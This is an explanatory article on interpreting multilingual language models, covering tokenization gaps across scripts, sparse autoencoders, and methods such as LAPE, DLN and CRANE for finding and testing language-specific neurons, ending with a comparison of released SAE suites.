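# Scalable methods for interpreting neurons and features in multilingual language models

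## What is inside a multilingual model, and what interpreting it means

A multilingual language model is a neural network that processes text in many languages with a single set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Interpreting such a model means working out what its internal parts respond to and what they contribute to its output, in terms a person can check. Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability when it examines the model's weights and internal signals, not only its inputs and outputs.

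Developers could in principle train a separate model for each language, but most languages have too little text for that. In joint training, a language with little text benefits from what the model learns from the others. But all the languages share a limited number of weights, and the resulting loss of quality is called the curse of multilinguality. *ATLAS* (2025), a study of scaling laws for multilingual training, combines both effects in one formula for a model's prediction error on a given language. The number of languages K appears in both a capacity term A·K^φ / N^α, where N is the size of the model, and a data term B·K^ψ / D^β, where D is the amount of training text in that language. The exponent φ determines how much larger the model must be as languages are added. A negative ψ means that each language needs less text of its own, because the model also learns from text in the others.

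It is unclear how much a model's performance must suffer as languages are added. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity of a model's representation space need only grow logarithmically with the number of languages, but its experiments still found a curse in practice, which varied with data, compute and how it was measured. Either way, languages share parts of the model, so each language is unlikely to have its own separate block of weights.

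English usually has the largest share of the training text, most of which comes from the web. Estimates of English's share of the web vary. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) reports English on 49.5% of websites in August 2026, Spanish on 6.0% and German on 5.9%. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism*, which counts pages instead of sites, puts English at only about 20% and Chinese at 19%. Common Crawl, whose web archive feeds many training sets, launched a project in December 2024 to address the overrepresentation of English in its collection. Smaller languages can have far less text. The sample mixture in *TokEval* (2026) is 36.9% English web text and 33.4% text in thirty other languages combined, and the rest is mathematics and code. Among those thirty, Russian has 266 times as much text as Tamil, a gap meant to mimic real datasets.

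### From a sentence to tokens

A model given the unfinished Spanish sentence "El agua está muy" ("the water is very") might continue it with *fría* ("cold"). First, a tokenizer, a separate program that developers finalize before training, cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single bytes. It then gives the model each token's number in a fixed vocabulary. The tokenizer of Qwen3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a vocabulary of 151,669 entries, according to *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026), which compares seven tokenizers on 100 languages.

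All seven use byte pair encoding, which starts from very small pieces and repeatedly merges the pair that most often occurs side by side in a sample of text. Common Spanish words soon become single tokens, but a language that is rare in the sample gets few merges, so its words stay in fragments. Encoding text as bytes makes this worse because an English letter takes one byte, while a Cyrillic, Arabic or Devanagari character takes two or three and a Chinese character takes three or four. *Structural Silence* (2026) describes a further problem for Bengali, whose marks attach on either side of a base letter and form clusters that standard tokenizers do not split cleanly.

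The number of tokens needed for similar text varies widely between languages. *The African Language Tax* (2026) measured tokens per word on FLORES, a collection of professionally translated sentences, using OpenAI's o200k_base tokenizer. It counted 1.22 for English, 2.29 for the median African language and 10.87 for N'Ko, a West African language with its own script. *Tokenization Disparities as Infrastructure Bias* (2025) found an average of 50.2 tokens per sentence for Latin script and 357.2 for the Myanmar script. These figures are only rough, since "word" means different things in different languages, and Gubler warns against comparing tokens per word across languages.

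The number of tokens a text is split into depends mainly on how much of the tokenizer's vocabulary the developers give to its script, so text in a non-Latin script need not be split into many small pieces. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, and *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) found that the tokenizer of Google's Gemma models gave the two versions of a sentence nearly the same number of tokens. For Hindi, Gemma 3's tokenizer averages 9.3 bytes per token, compared with 1.7 for that of GPT-2, from 2019. Newer models have narrowed the gap for several languages, but *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) still found non-Latin scripts at a disadvantage in Qwen3.5-4B.

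This matters for interpretation because a model's internal parts produce one value per token. A sentence in Burmese yields about seven times as many values as one in a Latin-script language, and each value covers a smaller piece of meaning, so averaging over tokens weights the two sentences unevenly. The model also uses part of its network to reassemble split words. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) places this in the earliest layers, typically layers 0 to 3.

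### Through the layers

Inside the model, each token number first selects a vector from a large table. In Qwen3-8B, a version with eight billion weights, that vector has 4,096 entries. It is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two blocks, attention and a feed-forward network. Leaving out some normalisation steps, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update as

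x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + FeedForward(x′)

where x is the residual stream as it enters the layer and x″ the stream as it leaves. Since every block only adds something, a researcher can split the final prediction into the contributions of single blocks, and often of smaller parts.

Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a set of weights over the earlier tokens, then copies in a weighted mixture of the information in their vectors. In the example sentence, the adjective has to be *fría*, not *frío*, because *agua* is feminine even though it takes the masculine-looking article *el*. The model can predict the right form at *muy* only if attention carries the gender over from *agua*.

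The feed-forward network treats each token on its own, and it is where the neurons are. In the gated design that many current models use, a neuron has a vector of gate weights g, a vector of input weights k and a vector of output weights v. Its activation for a token is the single number

s = SiLU(x′·g) × (x′·k)

in which SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes strongly negative ones towards zero. The neuron then adds s·v to the residual stream. It therefore has two sides to interpret, the inputs that switch it on and the direction it writes. One could imagine a neuron that is active after feminine nouns and writes a direction favouring feminine endings. After the last layer the model multiplies the residual stream by an output matrix, which gives a score to every token in the vocabulary.

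### Why single neurons are hard to read

Interpreting a model by noting what each neuron responds to is difficult because a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron, in a small model with 512 of them, that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text. Anyone who looked only at its activations on Korean would have concluded that it was specific to Korean.

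The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that spans many of them. A thousand-dimensional space has room for only a thousand directions at exact right angles to each other, but far more at nearly right angles. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active concept looks like faint activity in others, an effect called interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed superposition in tiny networks that had to represent five concepts in two dimensions. When many concepts were active at once, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was rarely active, the network represented more than two despite the interference, which a purely linear network never did.

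Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to several concepts. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on-off neuron and four concepts, A to D, which never occur together and each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model must guess among three options the rest of the time, and its average error is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two options, and the error falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes concepts, even when nothing is in superposition. Researchers still disagree about how much neurons mix concepts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of units as the units usually used in their place.

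### The sparse autoencoder

That replacement is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It rebuilds each activation vector from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. The entries are its features. With x now standing for the activation vector, the encoder and decoder are

f = ReLU(E·x + b)

x̂ = D·f + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so f is a list of feature strengths, most of them zero. Each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature, b and c are learned offsets, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the sum of the feature strengths. The penalty makes the SAE tend to use few features at a time.

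Suppose a layer has only two neurons and has to carry four concepts, with these invented directions:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French text | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Korean text | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Computer code | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Poetry | −0.8 | 0.6 |

Neuron 1 goes up for both French and code, so its value alone cannot distinguish them. Suppose a token from a French novel produces the activation (1.2, 1.6). The encoder multiplies it by each of the four directions and subtracts 0.2, which gives 1.8 for the French feature and zero for the other three. The decoder returns 1.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.08, 1.44), which differs from the original by a tenth of its length. This difference is called the reconstruction error. A second token, from a French comment in a computer program, gives (2.0, 1.0), and the SAE splits it into French at 1.8 and code at 0.8. A token that was equally French and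 Korean would cancel to (0, 0) and activate neither feature, so the packing works only because such tokens are very rare.

This SAE's width, the number of features it has, is 4. Its L0, the average number of features active on a token, is 1.5 over the two tokens. A feature that never fires on any text is dead and wastes a place in the dictionary. Real SAEs are typically 16 to 128 times as wide as the vectors they rebuild, according to Zhang and colleagues. Some designs fix L0 by keeping only the k strongest features on each token. Reconstruction error deserves more attention than it usually gets. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) points out that any analysis of an SAE's features misses whatever the SAE fails to rebuild.

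### The size of the task

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a free suite of SAEs from the Qwen team, has a separate SAE for each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. Each SAE has 65,536 features, a figure that *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) confirms. That makes 2,359,296 features for a model that is small by current standards. At one minute per feature, one person would need nearly twenty working years to look at them all, even with examples in only one language.

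A label is a short written description of what a neuron or feature responds to, such as "French text". Ablation removes a unit's contribution, or replaces it with a neutral value such as its average, to see how the output changes. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model generates text, h′ = h + αd, where h is the original state, d the direction and α the strength; a negative α suppresses the feature. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect something they chose beforehand. In the simplest kind, as the blog post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains it, researchers average a model's activations over many texts about cats and treat the result as the direction for cats.

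Whether these methods scale to millions of units and dozens of languages depends on the resources they need, their coverage and their accuracy. Resources include compute, money and human hours, and a method that needs little of one may need a lot of another. Ablation, for example, needs no labelling staff but usually requires a new run of the model for every unit. Coverage is the share of units, layers, languages or scripts for which a method gives a usable result, and it can have unexpected gaps. For instance, the Qwen team excluded extremely large activations from SAE training, and in Qwen3-8B those occur mostly on the first token of a text.

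Accuracy is the hardest to pin down, because a label can look right on the examples that inspired it and fail elsewhere. The same blog post describes a feature that researchers had taken to mean "God" but that could fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) offer a usable scale for judging labels in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They consider a label weakly supported if the only evidence is a selection of texts that activate the feature, and moderately supported if it correctly predicts activity on unseen texts, including texts where the feature should be inactive. Stronger support requires testing the label on near misses and deliberate counterexamples. They ask for similar care with interventions, because replacing an activation with its SAE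 reconstruction also removes the reconstruction error, and this alone can change the output.

### A shared middle

Much of the search for language-related units is guided by a hypothesis about how multilingual models work. Processing in the early layers depends heavily on the input language, sentences with the same meaning converge on similar representations in the middle layers whatever their language, and the late layers specialise again for the output language. If so, units tied to one language should cluster near the two ends. The middle stage is the most contested, with some researchers describing a neutral shared space and others arguing that processing passes through English. Qian and Scherrer tested the order of processing by copying internal states from successful translations into failing ones. In a Gemma model with 34 layers, a general push towards English appeared at layers 15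 and 16, the content of the sentence at layer 17, and the choice of a particular non-English language only at layer 24. This fits the late specialisation but is hard to reconcile with a neutral middle. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) cites evidence that writing a non-Latin-script language in Latin letters activates a largely different set of features, so some units that seem tied to a language may instead be tied to a script.

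## Finding and testing the neurons that respond to a language

If the layers near a model's two ends handle particular languages, some of their neurons should be active far more often in one language than in others. Counting how often each neuron is active in each language takes less compute than any other way of finding them. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) turned these counts into a score called language activation probability entropy (LAPE). Most later work on language neurons uses LAPE, modifies it or proposes an alternative.

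### The LAPE procedure

A researcher runs text in each language through the model and records, for every neuron, the share of tokens on which it is positive. In the gated design, "positive" refers to the gate value SiLU(x′·g), which is only the first factor of the neuron's activation. If p_k is the share for language k, dividing it by the sum of the shares gives q_k, and the q values for all languages add up to one. The score is their entropy:

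LAPE = −Σ q_k ln q_k

This entropy is low when one or two languages dominate and highest when all the shares are equal, where it equals the logarithm of the number of languages.

Suppose a neuron is positive on 40% of Thai tokens and on 2% of the tokens in each of three other languages. Dividing each share by their sum, 0.46, gives a q of 0.870 for Thai and 0.043 for each of the others. Thai contributes 0.122 to the entropy and the others contribute 0.136 each, for a total of 0.53 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The maximum for four languages is ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

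A neuron that is positive on 4% of Thai tokens and 0.2% of the others gets the same score, because the division removes the overall level. Tang and colleagues therefore add an activity threshold. They keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, but only those whose share in at least one language exceeds the 95th percentile of all the shares in the model. In the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA-2, that threshold was 0.515, so the Thai neuron, at 0.04, would have failed. A neuron belongs to every language in which its share exceeds the threshold, so it can belong to more than one.

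LAPE needs no training. Tang and colleagues used 100 million Wikipedia tokens for each of seven languages, and one pass over that text scores every neuron, about 2.29 million in the largest model. They also tried comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning on a single language, but this requires training a separate model for each language and showed no clear language pattern. Andrylie and colleagues have since applied the LAPE score to SAE features.

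In the largest LLaMA-2, LAPE identified about 23,000 neurons. Six of the languages had between 4,980 and 6,154 each, and English had 836. Tang and colleagues then set the neurons of one language at a time to zero and had GPT-4 grade the model's answers from 1 to 10. Without its Chinese neurons, the model's Chinese score fell from 4.30 to 2.46, while its Vietnamese score barely changed, from 3.70 to 3.64. One answer in Simplified Chinese became a jumble of Traditional characters and English. The effect was much less specific to one language when the languages were related. Zeroing the French neurons lowered the French score from 4.19 to 2.50 and the Spanish score from 3.51 to 2.29.

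The neurons' locations also roughly fit the hypothesis of a shared middle. The second layer had about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and the last four had more than 1,000 each. But when *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) ran LAPE on 21 languages in four newer models, it found the neurons mostly in the later layers. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Llama-3.1-8B, where two thirds of LAPE's neurons are in the last eight of 32 layers and only 4% are in the first five. So in this model, LAPE finds little sign of the early stage that supposedly handles the input language.

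### What a count of positive values misses

LAPE uses only whether a neuron's value is above zero, so it ignores differences in size among positive values and among negative ones. If a neuron is positive on every token in four languages, its score is the maximum, 1.39, and LAPE discards it, even if the size of its values clearly distinguishes one language. For example, suppose that 80% of the neuron's Thai values exceed 2, but only 5% of its values in each of the other three languages do. If the four languages are equally common, guessing "Thai" whenever the value exceeds 2 will be right 84% of the time.

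The 2026 paper's method, Distribution-aware Language Neurons or DLN, compares the whole distributions. For every pair of languages it computes the overlap coefficient

S = ∫ min(p(v), q(v)) dv

where p and q are the two languages' distributions of the neuron's gate value v. S is the area that the two histograms have in common, 1 if they are identical and 0 if they never meet. In the example, Thai overlaps with each of the others by 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.25. The method then considers every way of splitting the languages into two groups and takes the split whose highest overlap across the divide is lowest. Here that leaves Thai on its own. The smaller group gives the neuron its language or languages. Finally, the method keeps only neurons whose overlap falls below a percentile threshold. At the 1% setting, this was 0.40 in Llama-3.1-8B, so the example passes.

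With 400 bins per histogram, computing the overlaps for all 458,000 neurons took only about 12 seconds on an ordinary processor, and cutting the bins to 50 changed almost nothing. The choice of measure matters more. Other measures of how the histograms differ in shape selected nearly the same neurons, but measures that also count distance, such as the Wasserstein distance, favoured neurons with large swings in activation and roughly halved the selectivity.

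The researchers tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B and on SmolLM3-3B, a smaller open model, with 100,000 Wikipedia tokens in each of seven languages. For each language, they replaced the gate values of its neurons with the neurons' average over the other six languages. They measured the damage as the rise in the model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on held-out Wikipedia text, in nats, for the neurons that DLN assigned to a single language:

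| Language | LAPE neurons | Damage | DLN neurons | Damage | DLN damage if set to zero instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 0.004 | 188 | 1.466 | 0.011 |
| Chinese | 715 | 0.332 | 27 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| French | 822 | 0.141 | 780 | 1.208 | 0.297 |
| Spanish | 619 | 0.075 | 616 | 1.843 | 0.165 |
| Vietnamese | 442 | 0.918 | 199 | 1.662 | 0.881 |
| Indonesian | 1,057 | 0.336 | 915 | 0.605 | 0.419 |
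| Japanese | 871 | 2.169 | 247 | 1.596 | 0.834 |

A rise of 1.466 nats means the probability of the correct token typically drops to less than a quarter of what it was. On Wikipedia, DLN's selection does 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to its own language as LAPE's, averaged over the languages. On FLORES+, a later release of the FLORES sentences, it does 5.4 times as much.

That headline figure depends a good deal on English and more on the replacement value. Without English, the table gives a ratio of about 3.6. If the neurons are set to zero, as in Tang and colleagues' experiments, rather than to the other languages' average, DLN's advantage shrinks to about 2.4. To test whether the average does more damage simply because it moves the selected neurons a long way, the researchers moved random neurons in the same layers equally far. This did only about 1% as much damage.

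About 70% of DLN's English neurons have a negative average on English text and an average well above zero over the other languages. They are mostly off in English and on elsewhere, so "not English" would describe many of them better than "English". Setting them to zero does nothing because they are already close to zero on English text, but they clearly affect what the model writes. Interventions on these negative-range neurons moved output from English into another language in 75% of cases, compared with 15% for the positive-range neurons and 1% for LAPE's. In the opposite direction, into English, the positive-range neurons and LAPE's both succeeded in at least 96% of cases, compared with 71% for the negative-range ones.

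Of the neurons that DLN links to Chinese, 93.3% are also assigned to other languages, most often only Japanese. DLN appears to fail on Chinese if these shared neurons are ignored. Replacing the 232 neurons assigned to the Chinese-Japanese pair raises the loss by 1.24 nats in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. The two languages share many characters, so some of these neurons may respond to the script. In Qwen3-4B, which saw far more Chinese in training, 83.4% of the Chinese neurons are still shared with other languages.

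The DLN paper compares these shared neurons with those selected by a variant of LAPE from *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (Zhang, Lai and colleagues, 2026). The variant subtracts a multiple of a neuron's highest activation share from its entropy, which favours neurons that are very active in at least one language. A neuron that passes a threshold in only one language is classed as language-specific, one that passes in all of them as general, and one that passes in any number in between as "language-related". The DLN paper's introduction reports that its method selects 2.1 times fewer multi-language neurons than this variant, but its tables show a larger difference. Across the four most common groups, the variant selects 1,329 neurons and DLN selects 465, a factor of 2.86. Disabling a DLN neuron does, on average, about seven times as much damage as disabling one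 selected by the variant.

The researchers also report a selectivity score, the damage to the target languages divided by the average damage to the rest:

Selectivity = Σ (mean damage inside the target group) / Σ (mean damage outside it)

with both sums running over the targets. Averaged over the seven languages, it was 22.8 for LAPE, 126.0 for the variant by Zhang, Lai and colleagues and 273.7 for DLN. These numbers look more dramatic than they are because the denominator is close to zero, so a difference of a thousandth of a nat can double the score. When all three methods select the same number of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, DLN is 4 to 8 times as selective as LAPE but only 1.1 to 1.9 times as selective as the variant. Anyone who already uses the variant would gain little in selectivity by switching, though they would gain the negative-range English neurons.

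DLN also keeps a larger share of its selectivity than LAPE when neurons are selected on their full activation instead of their gate value. The full activation would be the more natural measure because it is what a neuron writes to the residual stream, but it is positive about half the time in every language, which leaves LAPE with almost nothing to compare. Switching to it reduced LAPE's selectivity from 22.8 to 4.5 and DLN's from 273.7 to 193.9.

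### Selecting neurons by their effect on the output

A neuron can be active mainly in one language without the model depending on it, and this seems to be true of most of the neurons LAPE selects. LAPE selected 4,587 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, and DLN also assigned 989 of them to a single language. Replacing those 989 raised the loss by an average of 0.265 nats. Replacing the other 3,598 raised it by 0.103, although there were more than three times as many.

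Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, try to select for dependence from the start. Their method takes the model's output score for a text and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, so that each neuron receives a share in proportion to its contribution. The shares at every layer add up to the same total. This is layer-wise relevance propagation. Each neuron ends up with one relevance value per text and therefore a distribution of values per language. CRANE then computes the kurtosis of that distribution,

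kurtosis = E[(R − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

where R is the relevance, μ its mean and σ its standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when a neuron matters very much for a few texts and little for the rest. CRANE selects neurons whose kurtosis is high in the target language. Le and Li offer only an intuition for why this should indicate a language, and they do not claim that kurtosis is the best statistic. The method also costs more than LAPE, since every text needs a backward pass as well as a forward one.

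They tested it on LLaMA-2-7B by setting the selected neurons to zero and running a multiple-choice test in each of three languages:

| Neurons set to zero | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| CRANE, English | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
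| Random, matched to Chinese | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |

Removing CRANE's Vietnamese neurons lowers the model's Vietnamese score far more than removing LAPE's, to below the 25% expected from guessing. But CRANE's neurons are hardly specific to Vietnamese, because removing them also lowers the English score by more than ten points. CRANE does not work for Chinese on this test, because removing random neurons lowers the Chinese score more than removing the ones CRANE selected.

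Le and Li's summary measure, LangSpec-F1, penalizes damage to other languages fairly lightly. It combines a precision, the target's drop divided by the sum of that drop and the largest drop in any other language, with a recall, the target's drop divided by its original score. For the Vietnamese neurons, the precision is 0.149 / (0.149 + 0.106) = 0.58 and the recall is 0.149 / 0.372 = 0.40, which gives a combined score of 0.47. This is the highest score in the table, even though disabling these neurons also removes half of the model's margin over guessing in English. Le and Li call such neurons language-selective but non-exclusive, which seems fair for Vietnamese. On the evidence so far, CRANE is better at finding important neurons than at finding ones that matter for only one language.

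Research outside language identification also supports the view that firing rates are weak evidence of effect. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2026) looked for neurons behind stereotyped answers in four languages and three models. It compared two methods. The first used LAPE's entropy, but across biased and neutral text instead of across languages. The second raised each neuron from zero to its actual value in steps and added up the effect on the answer. Silencing the low-entropy neurons cut measured bias by 1% to 20%, while silencing the neurons found by the second method cut it by 22% to 85%.

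### Switching the output language

Language neurons can also be used to control which language a model answers in. The largest LLaMA-2 often answered in English when the question was in another language. To correct this, Tang and colleagues raised the activations of the neurons for the question's language to their average value in that language. The share of answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 87% to 99% for Chinese, and the quality of the answers stayed about the same or improved slightly.

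Gurgurov and colleagues set a harder task, which was to make the model answer in a language that nobody had asked for. They put six simple questions, such as "How are you today?", to Llama-3.1-8B in 21 languages. For each target language they switched off the neurons of the question's language and added to each target-language neuron i its average value in that language:

a_i ← a_i + b_i

An automatic classifier then identified the language of the answer. With the top 5% of neurons by LAPE score, this worked in 55.4% of cases. Overwriting the neurons with their averages, as Tang and colleagues had done, worked in 42.8%. The third option, adding the difference between a neuron's average in the target language and its average in the other twenty, worked in 51.2%. Gurgurov and colleagues think addition does better because it keeps more of the information the neuron already carried. Switching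 off the source language's neurons also matters, since addition alone reached only 43.3%.

The results behind these averages differ widely between languages. Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German were easier to force than languages with little training text. Having many neurons evidently isn't enough to make a language easy to force. At the 1% setting, Tibetan had 1,492, more than any other language, while English had 61. Six questions are also a narrow test, and a nonsensical answer passes the language classifier as long as it is in the right language.

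Gurgurov and colleagues also turned off the neurons for one language after another while asking questions in English. With its English neurons off, Llama-3.1-8B answered in Spanish, French and sometimes Russian. With the French neurons also off, it answered mostly in Russian, though some English remained. Setting the neurons to zero was not enough to produce this effect, so the researchers had to set them to −1, and to −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo, another open model. SiLU, the activation function in the gates, never returns a value below about −0.28, so these settings put the network in states that its gates cannot produce. This may partly explain the order of the fallback languages.

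Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) report much higher success in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*. They amplified LAPE neurons for 18 languages, including Quechua, Haitian Creole and Swahili, in three small models from the Qwen, Gemma and SeaLLMs families. On average, the output shifted towards the target language in over 90% of cases. But a case counts as a shift if the intervention improves the odds of the target-language answer at all, even if the model would still give the original one. The figure is therefore not comparable with the 55.4% above, where the model had to write the answer. Even by this lenient measure, moving from Indonesian to Malay, a very similar language, worked in only 48% to 86% of cases.

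### Whether the neurons improve performance

Amplifying the neurons of a poorly served language would be very useful if it also made the model better at tasks in that language. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They tried several replacement values for the neurons' activations on two benchmarks: XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and XQuAD, which asks the model to find the answer to a question in a given passage. For languages with little training text, accuracy improved by less than one percentage point.

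Rahmanisa and colleagues found similar results in six models on three tests of reasoning and knowledge. Amplifying a language's own neurons changed average accuracy by −0.8 to +1.3 points. Amplifying another language's neurons usually lowered accuracy, by up to 7.2 points on a test of pronoun resolution.

In their translation tests, the prompt sometimes asked the 7-billion-weight SeaLLMs model to translate English into "the target language" without naming it. Amplifying the French neurons then raised the model's score from 0.3 to 25.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. When the prompt named French, the same intervention lowered the score from 30.5 to 29.1. Amplifying the neurons therefore substituted for naming French in the prompt but did not make the model better at translating.

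Gurgurov and colleagues disagree with the negative result. They report improvements of up to 10–20% on four benchmarks, especially within a language family, and credit their additive method and wider choice of languages. Some of this evidence is weak. Guessing on XNLI gives 33%, since it has three possible answers. Before any intervention, Mistral-Nemo scored between 32.7% and 34.9% in every language, and Llama-3.1-8B scored below 40% in every language but English. Urdu started at 13.0% in Llama, and Urdu and Hindi were the two languages that improved under almost any intervention. A score that far below chance suggests that the model often gave no valid answer, which almost any disturbance might fix. Their other benchmarks don't all have this problem, so some of the gains may be real, but they don't establish that language neurons carry ability from one language to another.

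Neurons that several languages share may be better candidates. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) follows up on the negative result by using the overlap between languages' neurons to choose a bridge language for a low-resource language. The choice is not obvious, because earlier work on the multilingual model BLOOM found that similar languages do not always share many neurons. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) identifies neurons that move the model's internal state from one language's region of activation space to another's. Many of these neurons are not specific to any language, so a search for language-specific neurons would miss them.

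### Choosing the settings, and spotting a bad selection

The right threshold depends on the purpose. A looser threshold helps with control. In Gurgurov and colleagues' experiment, selecting the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 1% raised the success rate from 42.3% to 55.4%. But a looser threshold doesn't help with interpretation. DLN's selectivity on SmolLM3-3B fell by more than half when the threshold went from 1.5% to 5%, and as Tang and colleagues switched off more French neurons, the damage to Spanish also grew. A reasonable approach is to start with a strict threshold and loosen it only if an intervention proves too weak.

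The corpus can be much smaller than Tang and colleagues' 100 million tokens. If tokens were independent, 100,000 would be enough to estimate a 2% activation rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point. But tokens from one article share a topic, so it is better to take short passages from many documents than long passages from a few. Rahmanisa and colleagues suspect that one of their selections failed because its source, a small benchmark, had too little text. If one language's sample is mostly about football and another's is mostly about geography, a neuron for football will look language-specific. Translated sentences, such as those in FLORES+, avoid this problem, but they make a small and rather uniform corpus.

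The same number of tokens also holds different amounts of text in different languages. At the rates that *The African Language Tax* measured for OpenAI's tokenizer, 100,000 tokens are about 82,000 words of English but 9,200 of N'Ko. Gurgurov and colleagues instead used 500 megabytes per language, which favours Latin script because its letters take fewer bytes.

A neuron is "language-specific" only relative to the languages the researcher included. Suppose the Thai neuron from the first example is also positive on 40% of tokens in Lao, a close relative. Adding Lao to the comparison raises the neuron's score from 0.53 to 0.97, and it may no longer count as specific. Leaving out related languages therefore makes more neurons look specific when they are not. Someone studying Thai should include Lao and preferably also an unrelated language that shares the script, if there is one. DLN's tests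 used seven languages and CRANE's three, so their neurons have had little testing against languages like these.

The replacement value should match the claim being tested. Zero suits neurons that are strongly positive in the target language and near zero elsewhere, but it can't test neurons that are already near zero in the target language, because it barely changes them. The average over the other languages works for both kinds. For amplification, Rahmanisa and colleagues got the best results with values recorded beforehand on text in the target language. They also tried the highest value within the current sentence, which worked badly for some languages. With an Indonesian sentence and Tamil as the target, it shifted the small Qwen model's output in 1% of cases, compared with 100% for the recorded values, presumably because Tamil neurons are barely active on Indonesian text.

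A few simple checks reveal most bad selections. The most important is to ablate an equal number of random neurons from the same layers, which exposed the problem with CRANE's Chinese neurons. The damage should be reported in a full table of target languages against tested languages, because an average over the other languages can hide severe damage to one related language, as when ablating the French neurons damaged Spanish. A test on which the model starts near chance cannot show damage, and an improvement on it means little. If a language has very few neurons and ablating them has no effect, the cause may be the measure or the replacement value, as with LAPE's English neurons, or the language may share its neurons with another language, as Chinese does with Japanese. LAPE and DLN take little compute to rerun, so it also helps to select the neurons twice, on separate halves of the corpus.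 Neurons that appear in only one selection probably reflect the particular texts.

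## Training a sparse autoencoder on many languages, and what it costs

A researcher can score a model's neurons straight away, but needs a trained SAE to get SAE features. Training one can take little compute. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports training runs of under an hour on one A40, a mid-range data-centre processor, with 5 to 50 million activation vectors. But Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much compute to train a set of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models as it used to train Gemma 2 9B, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Researchers therefore first have to decide whether to train an SAE or reuse a released one.

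### Reusing a released suite

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released the *Gemma Scope* suite of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Gemma 2 because the high cost of training was limiting SAE research outside industry. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extends the suite to the Gemma 3 models. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) provides SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, and *Qwen-Scope* covers seven Qwen models.

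| | Gemma Scope 2 | Llama Scope | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 3 at 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, base and chat versions | Llama-3.1-8B, base version | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B, all base versions except the 27B |
| Layers | All | All 32 | All |
| Places in each layer | Residual stream, attention output, feed-forward output | The same three | Residual stream |
| Width | 16k and 256k, up to 1 million at four layers | 32k and 128k | 32k to 128k |
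| L0 | 10 and 100, with 50 and 150 at four layers | 50 | 50 and 100 |
| Training text | Same distribution as Gemma 3's own pretraining text | SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, books, papers and code | Qwen's in-house pretraining data |
| Language mix | Not stated | Not stated, but skewed towards English | Not stated |
| Compute or storage | For the first Gemma Scope, the 15% and 20 pebibytes above | One A100 processor is enough to train an SAE | Not stated |

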